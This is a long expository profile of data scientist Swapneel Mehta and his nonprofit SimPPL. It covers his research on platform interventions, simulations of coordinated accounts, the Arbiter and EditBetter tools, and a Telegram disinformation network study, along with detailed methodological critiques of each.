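# Swapneel Mehta: career, research and the founding of SimPPL

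## Education, career and doctoral research at NYU

Swapneel Mehta is a data scientist who studies how misleading information spreads on social media and what platforms can do about it. He is executive director and co-founder of SimPPL, a nonprofit that builds tools for tracing online discussion, and a postdoctoral affiliate at Boston University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In April 2026 he joined the board of the Integrity Institute, a membership organization for people who work on platform safety. Mehta listed these roles on his home page, *Mehtaverse*, as of June 2026, and announced the board seat there.

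Mehta's titles changed that spring. In an April 2026 version of *Mehtaverse*, he still called himself a postdoc at both universities and SimPPL's founder. Two outside profiles, both titled *Swapneel Mehta*, describe the university work as past. One is from CSMaP, the research center at New York University (NYU) where he did his doctoral work, and the other is from DW Akademie, the training arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. "Affiliate" presumably means that the full appointments have ended, though he gives no end date.

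Mehta finished a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at D.J. Sanghvi College, part of the University of Mumbai, in June 2018. In a December 2023 CV, Mehta (2023) says he worked at CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, from March 2018 to July 2019 on neural networks that reconstruct the tracks of particles after a collision. He began his doctorate in data science at NYU in 2019. From May to December 2020 he was an intern at Adobe Research, working on software that recommends trending hashtags for videos. He was a visiting researcher in Oxford's Torr Vision Group from August 2021 to June 2022, and he dates the founding of SimPPL to December 2021. He then had summer internships at Twitter (2022) and Slack (2023). He received his doctorate in August 2023 and in October began a joint postdoc at Boston University's Questrom School of Business and the Initiative on the Digital Economy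 at MIT's Sloan School, where he worked on platform governance and later on deception by AI agents.

Outside sources support most of this. NYU Center for Data Science's *Swapneel Mehta* lists him among its PhD alumni and mentions Adobe and CERN. The Policy Center, a Moroccan think tank, mentions the joint postdoc in its 2024 profile, *Swapneel Mehta*. Prototypes for Humanity's *Swapneel Mehta* instead lists a postdoc at Boston University and a staff position at MIT Sloan.

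At Twitter, Mehta worked with the Civic Integrity team, whose concerns included false claims about elections. His task was to improve the precision of a program that classified tweets by whether they contained civic or health misinformation. Precision is the proportion of flagged tweets that really are misinformation. His 2023 CV gives the improvement as 20%, on a system that scored over a million tweets a week, while the web version of his CV gives it as 30%. Neither version gives the starting precision or explains whether the gain is relative or in percentage points, so the uncertainty about its size is larger than the gap between the two figures.

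### The center and the thesis

Mehta joined NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) in February 2021. According to the Center for Data Science, he worked at CSMaP with the computational biologist Richard Bonneau and the political scientists Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker. He lists Bonneau and Nagler as his advisors in his web CV.

Researchers at CSMaP collect data from platforms to test claims about how social media affect politics. In one study of Russia's influence campaign on Twitter, they found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the campaign and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. The study covered only Twitter, where the campaign reached a small and highly partisan audience. Tucker, who co-directs the center, discussed the result with the Stanford podcasters Douek and Stamos. *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President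 Biden*, by Bisbee, Brown and colleagues, examined what YouTube recommended to 361 users with differing degrees of doubt about the 2020 election.

Mehta's thesis is titled *Towards Informed Interventions to Limit the Effects of Misleading Information on Social Networks*. An intervention here is any step that a platform or researcher takes to change what people see or do online, such as a warning label or a removal. Making an "informed" intervention requires knowing its effects, and his doctoral research studies this in two ways. He uses causal inference to estimate what past interventions changed. He also uses agent-based models, which simulate many simple individuals so that a researcher can test an intervention and watch how the group behaves. Mehta lists three such studies from his NYU years but doesn't state which of them form chapters of the thesis.

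The basic difficulty in causal inference is easy to write down. Let $Y(1)$ be the number of times people share a tweet if it carries a warning label, and $Y(0)$ the number if it does not. The effect of the label is $Y(1)-Y(0)$, but every tweet either gets the label or doesn't, so nobody ever sees both numbers. The tempting shortcut is to compare labeled tweets with unlabeled ones. That comparison equals

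$$\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{labeled}]}_{\text{effect of the label}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid \text{labeled}]-E[Y(0)\mid \text{unlabeled}]}_{\text{selection}}$$

where $E$ stands for an average. The second term is the amount by which the labeled tweets would have outrun the others anyway. Suppose labeled tweets get 35,000 retweets on average and would have got 40,000 without the label, while unlabeled tweets get 25,000. The label has cut sharing by 5,000, and the shortcut shows a rise of 10,000.

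### Twitter's interventions on Trump's tweets

CSMaP ran into this problem before Mehta arrived. Twitter labeled hundreds of thousands of tweets around the 2020 US election, and that December CSMaP's *Do Twitter Warning Labels Work?* (2020) reported that labeled tweets, especially Donald Trump's, kept spreading unless Twitter also blocked people from sharing them. Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021) studied this more fully in *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation*. They sorted Trump's tweets from November 1, 2020 to January 8, 2021, the day Twitter suspended him, into three groups: tweets left alone, tweets with a warning label (a "soft" intervention), and tweets that users could no longer retweet, reply to or like (a "hard" one). Their data came from a daily 10% sample of all tweets, which captured every tweet Trump wrote because he was retweeted so often.

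Twitter's hard block arrived within an hour on average and stopped further retweets. Labeled tweets spread further and longer than tweets with no label. Sanderson and colleagues then searched public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit for the same messages. The messages Twitter had blocked appeared more often on all three platforms than the other messages did, although they had the fewest likes on Instagram. On Reddit, they appeared in communities with over five times as many subscribers.

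Labels may backfire and blocks may push a message onto other sites, or Twitter may have picked the tweets that were going to spread furthest, which is the selection term above. Sanderson and colleagues' data could not separate the two explanations, so they did not conclude that the labels and blocks caused the spread.

Mehta's study tries to separate them. His page *Causal Inference* describes it as an extension of the 2021 analysis, carried out with James Bisbee, that estimates the causal effects of warning labels and tweet removal on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. He approaches such problems with what he calls synthetic counterfactuals. In the usual form of this method, the researcher takes a labeled tweet and looks for a weighted mixture of unlabeled tweets that spread in the same way until the label was applied. The mixture's spread after that point stands in for the missing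 $Y(0)$, and the difference between it and the labeled tweet's spread is the estimated effect.

This is especially hard for Trump's tweets. When Twitter acts within an hour, there is little history to match on, and Sanderson and colleagues found that the blocked tweets were already growing faster than the others in that first hour. The comparison tweets are also not independent of the labeled ones, because they came from the same account in the same weeks, often on the same subject, and a label on one may have changed how followers treated the next. Mehta acknowledges that causal effects are difficult to estimate in a network, but his description of the project gives no effect sizes that would help readers judge how well the method handled these problems.

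He presented the work in September 2022 at Stanford's first Trust and Safety Research Conference, and the *2022 TSRC Agenda* (2022) confirms the talk. In June 2026 his home page still listed the study as a working paper, dated May 2025 and intended for the journal *PNAS*, with Bisbee, Zeve Sanderson, Bonneau, Tucker and Nagler as co-authors.

On the same page, Mehta describes his research as "one of the first to show platforms" that an intervention can have meaningful effects elsewhere even if it seems ineffective on the platform that made it. The general idea was older, and some of the earlier work came from his own supervisors. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would stop recommending potentially harmful videos but leave them up. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020), Buntain, Bonneau, Nagler and Tucker studied how this affected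 the sharing of YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit. They used interrupted time series, a method that fits the trend before a change and looks for a break after it, over the eight months around the announcement. They found that sharing of videos labeled as conspiracy content trended downward, while sharing of other conspiracy-oriented content rose. They first posted the study in March 2020, eleven months before Mehta joined the center.

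Mehta's work was "one of the first" only in the narrow sense that it was an early attempt to estimate the causal effect of labels and removals on individual posts, tracked across four platforms. The more striking part of the claim, that an intervention can seem ineffective on the platform that applies it and still matter on others, depends on estimates in a paper not yet published in a journal. Mehta's talks at Facebook and Twitter in late 2021 were about his simulator rather than this work, according to his page *Simulating Social Networks*.

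### Reddit outages as a natural experiment

Twitter chose which of Trump's tweets to treat, but a researcher would much prefer that nobody chose. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control assigns the treatment more or less by accident. A site crash is a good candidate. Tanay Dhumal of Reuters reported on one Reddit outage that the company attributed to a faulty software update; a tracking site logged more than 152,000 user reports of trouble in the United States. Because an engineer's mistake is unrelated to that afternoon's news, the same hours on ordinary days can show what people would have shared if the site had stayed up.

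Mehta used outages in this way in a working paper with Kevin Aslett, Bonneau, Tucker and Nagler, listed in his 2023 CV as *Platform Outages Increase the Sharing of High-quality News on Reddit*. His causal inference page describes the project as a study of how a "reduction of feedback" affects the sharing of low-quality news. The idea seems to be that an outage cuts off votes and comments, so people who post dubious stories for the reaction have less reason to post. His summaries don't give the size of the effect, the number of outages or how he scored news quality. The paper was a working paper in December 2023 and is not among the selected publications on his 2026 home page.

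Several things could make this inference wrong. Outages may not be random. If a big story brings in enough visitors to crash the servers, outages will cluster on days when people are sharing different news anyway. Outages are also often partial. If the phone app fails and the website keeps working, the people still posting are a different group, perhaps one that reads better newspapers, so the result could change even if nobody's behavior did. Some users will save a link and post it when the site recovers, so the result could depend on how many hours after the crash the researcher counts. And if quality is measured as a proportion, it can rise because people share fewer bad links, even if they share no more good ones.

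Missing data worries methodologists for a related reason. *The Reddit Blackout*, by a researcher at GroupLens, examined 29,229 posts from one Reddit community in 2023, the year many communities went private in protest, and found none from the days of the blackout. The posts might have been deleted, or the download tool might have been unable to reach them. A crash could leave a similar gap, because an archive that collects posts through Reddit's API (the channel programs use to request data from a platform) may fail when Reddit does. Researchers can test for some of this, for instance by repeating the analysis on made-up outage dates and checking that no effect appears. Even if none does, the analysis would establish only the effect of a crash, which stops voting, commenting, reading and posting all at once. Attributing that effect to feedback alone requires a further argument.

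### Simulating coordinated accounts

Mehta's visit to Oxford led to *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations* (Mehta, State et al., 2022), a collaboration with Philip Torr and Atılım Güneş Baydin of Oxford, Bogdan State, and his NYU advisors. Coordinated inauthentic behavior, a term Facebook coined in late 2018, is when accounts work together to mislead others while hiding who runs them. Measuring how much such accounts change what everyone else sees would require comparing the same site over the same weeks with and without them, so the team built a simulated Reddit in which they could run both versions.

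Social scientists have long used agent-based models. In Thomas Schelling's 1969 model of segregation, simulated households with only mild preferences about their neighbors end up in sharply divided neighborhoods. Models of misinformation had often borrowed from epidemiology, with a rumor passing between friends like an infection. Mehta and colleagues objected that these models left out the ranking algorithm, which determines what most people see and which coordinated accounts try to manipulate. They chose Reddit because its posts are public and the company has described its ranking rules.

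They began with 2.7 million posts from r/politics, Reddit's main forum on US politics, and 23 million comments on them. They selected the 5,000 most active users who wrote these and gathered 5.1 million of those users' posts and comments from across Reddit. That activity covered nearly 32,000 communities, too many to simulate, so they grouped the communities into 26 broad categories. The paper's analysis uses 2,500 of the users.

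In each time step, simulated user $i$ draws a category $\gamma$ at random, weighted by the user's interests $\pi_i$, and then draws a number of interactions from a normal distribution with mean $\upsilon_{i,\gamma}$ and variance 1. The user browses a feed and votes, comments, posts or does nothing. Some agents instead follow a plan to act together against chosen communities. Their votes change the scores used to rank the feed, and ordinary users react to the new order. Mehta and colleagues run the model with and without the coordinated agents and compare how varied the recommended content is and what shares of views and engagement go to misleading content.

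Mehta and colleagues planned to study two kinds of attack: brigading, in which members of one community descend on another and vote its comments down, and the use of puppet accounts to repeat a story until it looks popular. They reported preliminary results for brigading, testing five of Reddit's ranking rules against attacks of about the same size. Under "Controversial", which promotes posts with many votes both up and down, views of disinformation rose much higher over time. Under "Rising", which promotes recent posts with many comments and upvotes, they almost disappeared. The researchers give no figures for either result. The difference makes sense because a downvote counts in a post's favor under "Controversial" but not under "Rising", though they don't explain how burying other people's comments leads to more views of disinformation.

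This is best read as a ranking of the rules within one model. The simulated people are among the heaviest users of a single political forum, and they never join or leave a community. Everyone in a run sees the same ranking rule, whereas real users switch between rules. The method for sorting communities put the right category first slightly less than half the time. Most importantly, Mehta and colleagues report no test of the model against a real campaign with measured effects.

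*Estimating the impact of coordinated inauthentic behavior on content recommendations* (2022) is the only peer-reviewed publication from the three studies, though it appeared at a workshop rather than in a journal. Oxford's record lists the workshop as one on agent-based modeling at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2022. Mehta says in an April 2024 version of *Mehtaverse* that the paper was one of three, out of 26, that the organizers chose for a talk.

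According to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (September 2026), the actual impact of coordinated accounts is still poorly understood because researchers have mostly worked on detecting them. The paper estimates their influence from records of who retweeted whom. *CoSimRec* (2026) is closer to Mehta's approach because it simulates whether planted content gets into ordinary users' recommendations as their reactions feed back into the system. The 2022 paper held the attack at roughly one size, while *CoSimRec* has separate settings for the proportion of coordinated accounts, how closely they synchronize and how well they disguise their message.

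Mehta named his own simulator SimPPL after the probabilistic programs he wrote it in. These programs are simulations that include random choices, and software can work backward from real data to infer their hidden settings. In September 2021, ten months before the workshop, a team also called SimPPL won a place in a New York competition for AI tools in local news.

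## SimPPL and its tools for tracing online discussion

The NYC Media Lab's AI and Local News Challenge, a competition, led SimPPL to shift from simulation towards tools for journalists. *Simulating Social Networks* describes Mehta's planned simulator as a tool for research on platforms like Facebook and Twitter. Local newsrooms knew who visited their sites but not who stayed away. *Journalism + AI* describes a system that uses social network activity to work out what those missing readers care about. Mehta's team ran a short pilot with VTDigger, a Vermont news site, and arranged another with the Yale Daily News, a student newspaper.

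SimPPL traces its history to 2017, when DJ Unicode began as a student group at D.J. Sanghvi College in Mumbai, where Mehta was an undergraduate. According to the NYU Center for Data Science, he co-founded the group and mentored students in research and software development. He added a research arm in 2019, and in the summer of 2021 he used a Google grant to teach a ten-week machine learning course to students from India's less prestigious universities. SimPPL began as a research collective that year and became a 501(c)(3), or US tax-exempt charity, in 2024.

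Dhara Mungra, the co-founder who runs much of the product work, did a master's degree in data science at NYU from 2019 to 2021. Mungra's *CV* (2026) lists the SimPPL role as starting in July 2022. For the first two years Mungra also worked as a data scientist at Bombora, a New York company, then joined SimPPL full time as product lead. Mungra now leads a team of eight to ten people and has also taught a course on AI products at the University of Mannheim since February 2026.

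This history probably explains why Mehta's title varies. He calls himself SimPPL's founder in his December 2023 CV, and his home page changed to co-founder only in the spring of 2026. But the Policy Center already called him a co-founder in 2024, CSMaP still calls him the founder, and another version of his page says that he founded SimPPL and co-leads it. The titles are compatible, since Mehta started the project, Mungra joined about seven months after the founding date Mehta gives, and both were there when it became a legal entity.

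Students still do much of the work. Prototypes for Humanity's *SimPPL*, a profile for an exhibition in Dubai, describes training students to build tools against misinformation as the organization's main activity. SimPPL's current program, NextGenAI, takes undergraduate teams in India, with support from Google and Mozilla. More than 82 students had been through the program by 2026, and SimPPL's health information project, Sakhi, began in it. According to Mungra's *Updates*, many of the engineers who built Arbiter, SimPPL's main product, started as fellows or interns.

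### Parrot Report

Parrot Report, the forerunner of Arbiter, began in June 2022 in a six-month fellowship run by JournalismAI, a London School of Economics program that helps newsrooms use AI. JournalismAI's *2022 Fellowship* lists four fellows on the team, two from The Times and The Sunday Times in London and two from Ippen Media, a German publisher. They wanted an early warning system for stories pushed by state-controlled media. It would group articles by story, measure how propagandistic each group was, then look for coordinated efforts to spread the stories.

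JournalismAI's *Tracing echoes our journey to the center of manipulated narratives* (2022) describes how the fellows collected over 25,000 articles from Russian media that mentioned Ukraine. They sorted the articles into 194 topics using Top2Vec, a program that places texts with similar meanings close together and treats each dense cluster as a topic. A second model marked passages that used propaganda techniques, and the fellows scored each topic by its number of marks. They then went through the topics by hand to decide which were narratives.

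A plain count like this rises with the amount of text, so a topic with 1,000 mildly slanted articles will outscore one with 50 very slanted articles unless the team divides by length. The fellows mention no such correction. The model also measures style, so a false story in sober prose would score low. Jeremy Gilbert, who leads Northwestern University's Knight Lab and advised the team, raised the more basic problem that a machine is unlikely to identify a manipulated narrative reliably if people can't. The fellows accepted that their method involved value judgments.

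The fellows needed Twitter data to trace how the stories spread, but they struggled to get academic access to it. Mehta writes that SimPPL partnered with them to study how material from two Russian state-backed outlets spread on Twitter. Some of this work is described in *Network analysis SimPPL*, a write-up on the website of SimPPL contributor Jhagrut Lalwani. It covers tweets linking to the state outlets RT and Sputnik and to Russia's foreign ministry, with about 7,030 distinct links in all. RT articles accounted for about 61% of the engagements. Some of the accounts had since been deactivated, which Lalwani takes as a reason to doubt what they shared, though he notes that Twitter may also deactivate accounts for inactivity.

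In April 2023 the project won $10,000 from WikiCred, a Wikimedia-backed fund for work on the credibility of online information. Mehta's news list records the grant as funding for Parrot Report, while SimPPL's timeline records it as funding for Arbiter, presumably because Parrot Report was becoming Arbiter.

### How Arbiter works

The early version, which Mehta called Arbiter Report, audited how news articles spread on social platforms. It looked for networks of accounts promoting the same content together, using only their sharing behavior and not the content itself. The same method therefore works in any language, but a group of enthusiastic volunteers who all share an article within minutes can look much like a covert network.

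SimPPL launched the current version of Arbiter as a beta in October 2025, and this version does analyze what people write. The fullest account of it comes from Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's content in bulk to organizations, including SimPPL. The account is promotional, so it is more reliable about Arbiter's design than about its performance.

Wikimedia Enterprise illustrates Arbiter with a debate over a new data center for training AI. Arbiter starts with thousands of posts on the subject from the nine platforms that SimPPL indexes, including Bluesky, YouTube, Reddit and X. It splits them into sub-narratives, which might include water use and electricity bills. It then identifies which accounts are making which claims and groups posts that make the same claim. Finally, it classifies the claims to pick out those worth checking, which might include "the center will use more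 water than the town" but not "the center will be ugly."

For each group of claims, Arbiter picks keywords and searches a copy of English Wikipedia that SimPPL downloads periodically. When it finds a relevant article, it requests the latest version from Wikimedia Enterprise. It compares the claim with that text, then shows the user a factual summary and links to the sources the article cites. Arbiter probably uses a stored copy because it makes searching the full text of Wikipedia much easier, and requests the latest version because the article may have changed since the download.

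Mistakes can accumulate along such a chain. Suppose five steps (grouping the posts, extracting the claim, choosing it for checking, finding the article, comparing the two) each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another. The whole chain then succeeds $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why an impressive demonstration of any one step is weak evidence that the final answer is right.

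Wikipedia also limits what Arbiter can check. A claim about yesterday's events, or about a local official, may have no article to match. Mehta says SimPPL works in more than 15 languages, but the search covers only the English edition, so the gaps are likely to be worst in the countries where SimPPL does much of its work. Arbiter also takes on whatever biases its trusted outlets have, although Wikimedia Enterprise presents the comparison with those outlets as a way to avoid "systemic bias".

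SimPPL does not appear to have published any test of Arbiter's accuracy, partly because the tool is new. Mungra records giving beta users an early version of the claim-finding and sourcing features only in the spring of 2026. In a fairly simple test, people would label a sample of posts by hand, and researchers would measure how many of the important claims Arbiter finds and how often its verdicts match those labels. For now, journalists can catch a bad match by following Arbiter's links, but they will find it much harder to notice a claim that Arbiter missed.

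### EditBetter

EditBetter sends information the other way, from social media to the volunteers who write Wikipedia. While someone edits an article, a side panel summarizes what people on social media are claiming about its subject. Wikimedia Enterprise's example is an article about semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug. The panel also shows source reliability ratings compiled from independent watchdogs and suggests related Wikipedia pages. The tool is meant to help editors make sure the article addresses circulating misconceptions.

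Mehta treats this as a hypothesis. His first step is to check whether editors who see the claims bring a draft closer to a "gold-standard" article, and SimPPL will build add-ons for use within Wikipedia only if they do. The result depends heavily on how he defines the gold standard. If it includes rebuttals of popular myths, editors who have a list of those myths will do better almost by definition.

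The panel could also make some articles worse. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to give each view space in proportion to its standing in reliable sources, and constantly seeing what's popular on X could pull them away from that. A coordinated campaign might also reach editors through the panel if enough fake accounts repeat its claim. The two tools would then form a loop, because Arbiter would check later claims against the article that EditBetter had influenced. A trial that scored articles only for completeness would not detect these problems.

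### Who should have access to platform data

Both tools depend on collecting posts from the platforms. Mehta told Wikimedia Enterprise that the "API apocalypse", when X, Reddit and others restricted access to their APIs, was a turning point for him. He argued that users create the data that platforms use to sell advertising but no longer have programmatic access to it. He said this led him to start building independent systems during his doctorate. That explains Arbiter better than it explains the original SimPPL, which he was presenting as a simulator in 2021, well before the main restrictions of 2023.

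Platforms can reply that restrictions protect privacy. Someone who posts in public expects people to read the post, but has not necessarily agreed to have it copied into an archive that will keep it even if the author deletes the original. The usual example of the danger is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app made by a university researcher. Most of those people had never used the app.

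I find neither argument complete.

Mehta's premise supports each user's claim to their own posts, but it doesn't establish that SimPPL has a claim to everyone's. To justify that, he also needs to argue that access serves the public interest, because nobody outside a platform can check its influence without data from many users. The privacy argument works better against open access than against access for vetted researchers. It's also weak when a company sells the same data, as X and Reddit have done since 2023, because charging a fee doesn't protect the privacy of the people who wrote the posts.

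YouTube's research API team and Bluesky's trust and safety team provide SimPPL with data, which addresses some of the privacy concerns but leaves SimPPL dependent on companies whose platforms it studies. Data donation, in which users download their own records and give them to researchers, is closer to Mehta's premise. Some of Mungra's students in Mannheim were working on a prototype in 2026.

### Bangladesh in 2024

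SimPPL's best-known claim of influencing a platform concerns Bangladesh, which held a national election on January 7, 2024. The ruling Awami League won 222 of the 298 available seats after the main opposition, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), boycotted the vote. EngageMedia's *For Bangladesh youth, 2024 is the year of election* reports that Facebook was the leading platform for political propaganda and disinformation about the election.

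In December 2023 the Tech Global Institute, a technology policy think tank, published a study of how the two parties used Facebook. Mungra lists it as joint work with SimPPL and says it analyzed nearly 500,000 pieces of content with 98 million interactions. Mehta's CV from the same month supports the connection by listing the institute among the organizations for which SimPPL built tools. According to Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024), which credits only the institute, the study showed that both parties reached millions of people using different strategies.

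At the end of May 2024, Meta announced that it had removed 50 Facebook accounts and 98 pages in Bangladesh for coordinated inauthentic behavior. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that had spent only about $60 on advertising and whose pages were followed by about 3.4 million accounts. Some pages posed as news organizations, and a few used the BNP's name while posting material against it. Meta's investigators linked the network to people associated with the Awami League and with the Center for Research and Information, a Bangladeshi nonprofit that Global Voices describes as the party's research wing. Dhaka Tribune reported that the party condemned the decision and accused Facebook of failing for years to stop hate speech in the country.

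On SimPPL's home page, an arrow leads from a "national-news feature" in early 2024 to a "Meta safety action". According to its timeline, Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, featured SimPPL before the removal, but the timeline doesn't include the article's title or findings. The only Rest of World item in Mehta's dated news list is from May 1, 2024, and is about Sakhi. DW Akademie makes a slightly stronger claim than SimPPL, stating that SimPPL's collaborations with reporters informed enforcement by Meta and X.

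Meta doesn't credit SimPPL. Franklin and colleagues write that they found the network through an internal investigation, which grew out of spammy activity that Meta had removed in the region the year before. They name outside researchers elsewhere in the report (the Croatian organization Gong, the Israeli Democracy Institute, and the Atlantic Council's DFRLab), so the omission of SimPPL is evidence against the idea that its work prompted the removal. SimPPL could still have played a smaller role, since Meta's staff could have read the December study or the press coverage during their investigation. Comparing the pages in the study with the pages that Meta removed would provide the best evidence. Without that comparison, the dates show only that SimPPL was studying political networks on Facebook in Bangladesh before Meta announced its action against one of them.

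SimPPL also says it flagged low-quality AI-generated content in Burkina Faso in 2025, before YouTube labeled it. It continued to work with the Tech Global Institute. The Daily Star reported on the institute's study of how coordinated networks spread gendered abuse, which examined nearly 25,000 Facebook posts from the run-up to the Bangladeshi election. Mungra also lists this study as a joint project. Another joint study covered India, Bangladesh, Indonesia, the Philippines and Kenya, where Mungra reports that influencers' political posts drew at least 50% more engagement than their other posts.

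### Funding, users and reach

In December 2023 Mehta said SimPPL's grants totaled $180,000. The grants listed in his CV add up to almost exactly that at the exchange rates of the time, but only if the sum includes some that were not solely for SimPPL's tools. These include £23,000 from UK Research and Innovation, shared with the Oxford group where he worked on simulation, and $40,000 from the Center for Tech and Society, which awarded him a personal fellowship that year. In May 2026 Mungra put the figure at $350,000, from funders including Google, Mozilla and the Wikimedia Foundation.

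A month later Mehta put the total at $2.5 million, raised "alongside our collaborators", and had added the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network to the list of supporters. On another version of his page, he says the money covers both Arbiter and Sakhi. The collaborators' share probably accounts for most of the difference between his total and Mungra's, though he gives no breakdown. In March 2026 SimPPL won a place in Fast Forward, a San Francisco accelerator for technology nonprofits.

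The figures for reach are much larger and easy to misread. Mehta and Wikimedia Enterprise both say that the posts SimPPL collects receive 100 billion views a month, while SimPPL's home page gives a figure of over two billion people a month. The two figures are at least consistent, since together they imply about 50 views per person, but people are harder to count than views. Someone who watches YouTube and reads X adds to the views on both, and an outsider usually can't tell that it's the same person. SimPPL doesn't explain how it arrived at two billion.

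Both figures describe the audience of the posts, most of whom have presumably never heard of Arbiter. Mungra's "100M+ users in 6 countries" must also be something like a count of the people whom partner organizations serve. In June 2026, Mehta reported that Arbiter's users included UN agencies, a national press agency, a national regulator and more than 70 journalists. SimPPL lists more than 75 journalists on its home page.

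## SimPPL's studies of Telegram, deepfakes and health advice

SimPPL also publishes its own research. The most detailed example is *Bridging Nodes and Narrative Flows* by Shah, Ranka and colleagues (2024), a study of pro-Russian disinformation on the messaging app Telegram. Mehta and Lynnette Hui Xian Ng of Carnegie Mellon University are co-authors. A Telegram channel broadcasts posts to its subscribers, and other channels can forward those posts to theirs. The researchers wanted a short list of channels that a moderator could target to stop false stories passing from one group of channels to another.

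### From 13 channels to a network

Shah and colleagues started with EUvsDisinfo, a database of debunked claims run by the European Union's diplomatic service. Of more than 10,000 entries, 78 cited Telegram as the source, and these led to 46 channels. They ranked the 46 by a citation index from the analytics site TGStat and kept 13 as "seed" channels. They then downloaded 922,770 posts from the seed channels.

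To build the network, they drew a link from one channel to another whenever the second forwarded a post from the first. Keeping only forwards after January 2022 left 1,748 channels and 2,421 links. A link records any forwarded post, whether or not it contains a false claim.

With this method, every link has a seed at one end. The researchers later collected another 125,266 messages from 12 channels they had singled out, but they know the other 1,700 or so channels only through their links to the seeds. The network would show no link between two of those channels even if they forwarded each other's posts every day. Almost any network collected this way would also have short paths, because every channel in it is one step from a seed. That explains the average path of 1.579 steps from one channel to another, which Shah and colleagues take as a sign that information can spread rapidly.

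The researchers divided the network with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups of channels with many links to each other and few to other channels. It starts with each channel in its own community. It then moves channels one at a time into a neighbor's community whenever the move raises modularity, which compares the number of links inside communities with the number expected by chance. When no move raises modularity, it treats each community as a single point and repeats the process. The result depends on a resolution setting, which the researchers chose after some experimenting.

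They found six communities, each containing between 4% and 31% of the channels. They ran a topic model on the seeds' messages to find out what each community discussed. One community, built around a channel called infodefSPAIN, discusses Russia's ties with Africa and Latin America. Most of the others promote Russian military success in Ukraine, so a channel's community may depend more on which seeds it interacts with than on what it posts.

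### The bridge score

Shah and colleagues score each channel on three standard measures:

- In-degree centrality, $d$, is the number of links pointing to the channel.
- Eigenvector centrality, $e$, gives more credit for links from channels that are themselves well connected. It solves $e_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j e_j$, where the sum runs over the channels $j$ that link to channel $i$ and $\lambda$ is a constant.
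- The clustering coefficient, $c$, is the proportion of a channel's neighbors that are linked to each other. A channel with four neighbors has six possible pairs, so if three pairs are linked, $c=0.5$.

They rescale each measure so that the lowest channel gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The score is then

$$\text{Bridge score} = 10d + 7e + 7c.$$

A channel called zachitniki, for example, has $d=1$, $e=0.547$ and $c=0.286$, which gives $10+3.83+2.00=15.83$.

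The last term appears to have the wrong sign. A bridge connects channels that otherwise have little to do with each other, so its neighbors should have few links among themselves. Shah and colleagues say this themselves: they describe low clustering as the mark of a bridge. Their formula nevertheless adds points for high clustering. The effect is easy to see by recalculating some of their scores with $1-c$ in place of $c$:

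| Channel | $d$ | $e$ | $c$ | Published score | Score with clustering reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lomovkaa | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.714 | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| warfakebelgorod | 0.571 | 0.929 | 1.000 | 19.2 | 12.2 |
| zarussia_1 | 0.857 | 0.546 | 0.533 | 16.1 | 15.7 |
| zachitniki | 1.000 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 15.8 | 18.8 |

Zachitniki has more incoming links than zarussia_1 and looks more like a bridge, yet it ranks lower. Warfakebelgorod has the highest possible clustering value and is third in the published ranking. The formula also doesn't use the six communities, so a channel can score well without connecting any two of them. Researchers looking for bridges more often use betweenness centrality, which counts how many of the shortest paths between other channels pass through a given channel.

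The researchers chose the weights by trying all 1,000 combinations of whole numbers from 1 to 10, removing the top-scoring channels each time, and keeping the combination that most reduced the network's density (the proportion of possible links that exist). This favors channels with many links, whether or not they connect separate groups. Because the researchers chose the weights to reduce density, the fall in density isn't independent evidence for the score. Much the same channels ranked highest whatever the weights were, which counts in the score's favor. But every combination rewards high clustering, so this consistency doesn't show whether clustering should raise or lower the score.

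The direction of the arrows is also unclear. A Telegram post shows which channel it came from, but not which channels later forwarded it, and the researchers don't explain how they traced posts leaving the seeds. The seeds' messages include 210,534 forwards from elsewhere, so the seeds should have by far the most incoming links. Yet lomovkaa, which doesn't seem to be a seed, has the highest in-degree in the network. Perhaps some arrows point the wrong way and the seeds were forwarding lomovkaa's posts. If so, some "bridges" would have supplied material to the seeds rather than spread the seeds' claims to new audiences.

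### Views and removals

Shah and colleagues describe the study's best-known figure, 3.1, in two different ways. In summarizing their contributions, they report that misinformation crossing between communities got 3.1 times more views than misinformation that stayed within one. In their detailed results, they use the same figure to compare views per message in the bridge channels with those in the seed channels. The second comparison doesn't track any false claim from one community to another, and they show no separate calculation for the first.

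Even the comparison between channels is hard to interpret. About 79% of messages in the bridge channels are forwards, compared with 23% in the seeds. Telegram's view counter includes views of a post's forwarded copies, so a forwarded post may display the audience of the original. A channel that mostly forwards popular posts from other channels would then seem to have a large audience of its own. The same caution probably applies to the average number of times each message was forwarded, which was 845 for the bridge channels and 147 for the seeds.

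The study's other main result is that removing 12 bridge channels increased the number of communities by 33.33%, from six to eight. The researchers had identified 14 channels but set aside two that were private.

Two extra communities is a small change, and some of it could be chance, because Louvain can give different results on different runs and Shah and colleagues report no repeats. Removing the channels with the highest clustering instead cut the count to five, and removing the 14 with the highest in-degree raised it to 228. The 228 is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that no single measure disrupted the network as much as the bridge score, but it is probably misleading too. The 14 appear to include two seeds, and removing a seed leaves every channel linked only to it with no connections, so the algorithm counts each one as a community.

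More importantly, channels in different communities can still forward each other's posts, and the average path grew only from 1.579 to 1.584 steps. The fall in density corresponds to about 60 of the 2,421 links. All 13 seeds, with about five million subscriptions between them, would still be posting.

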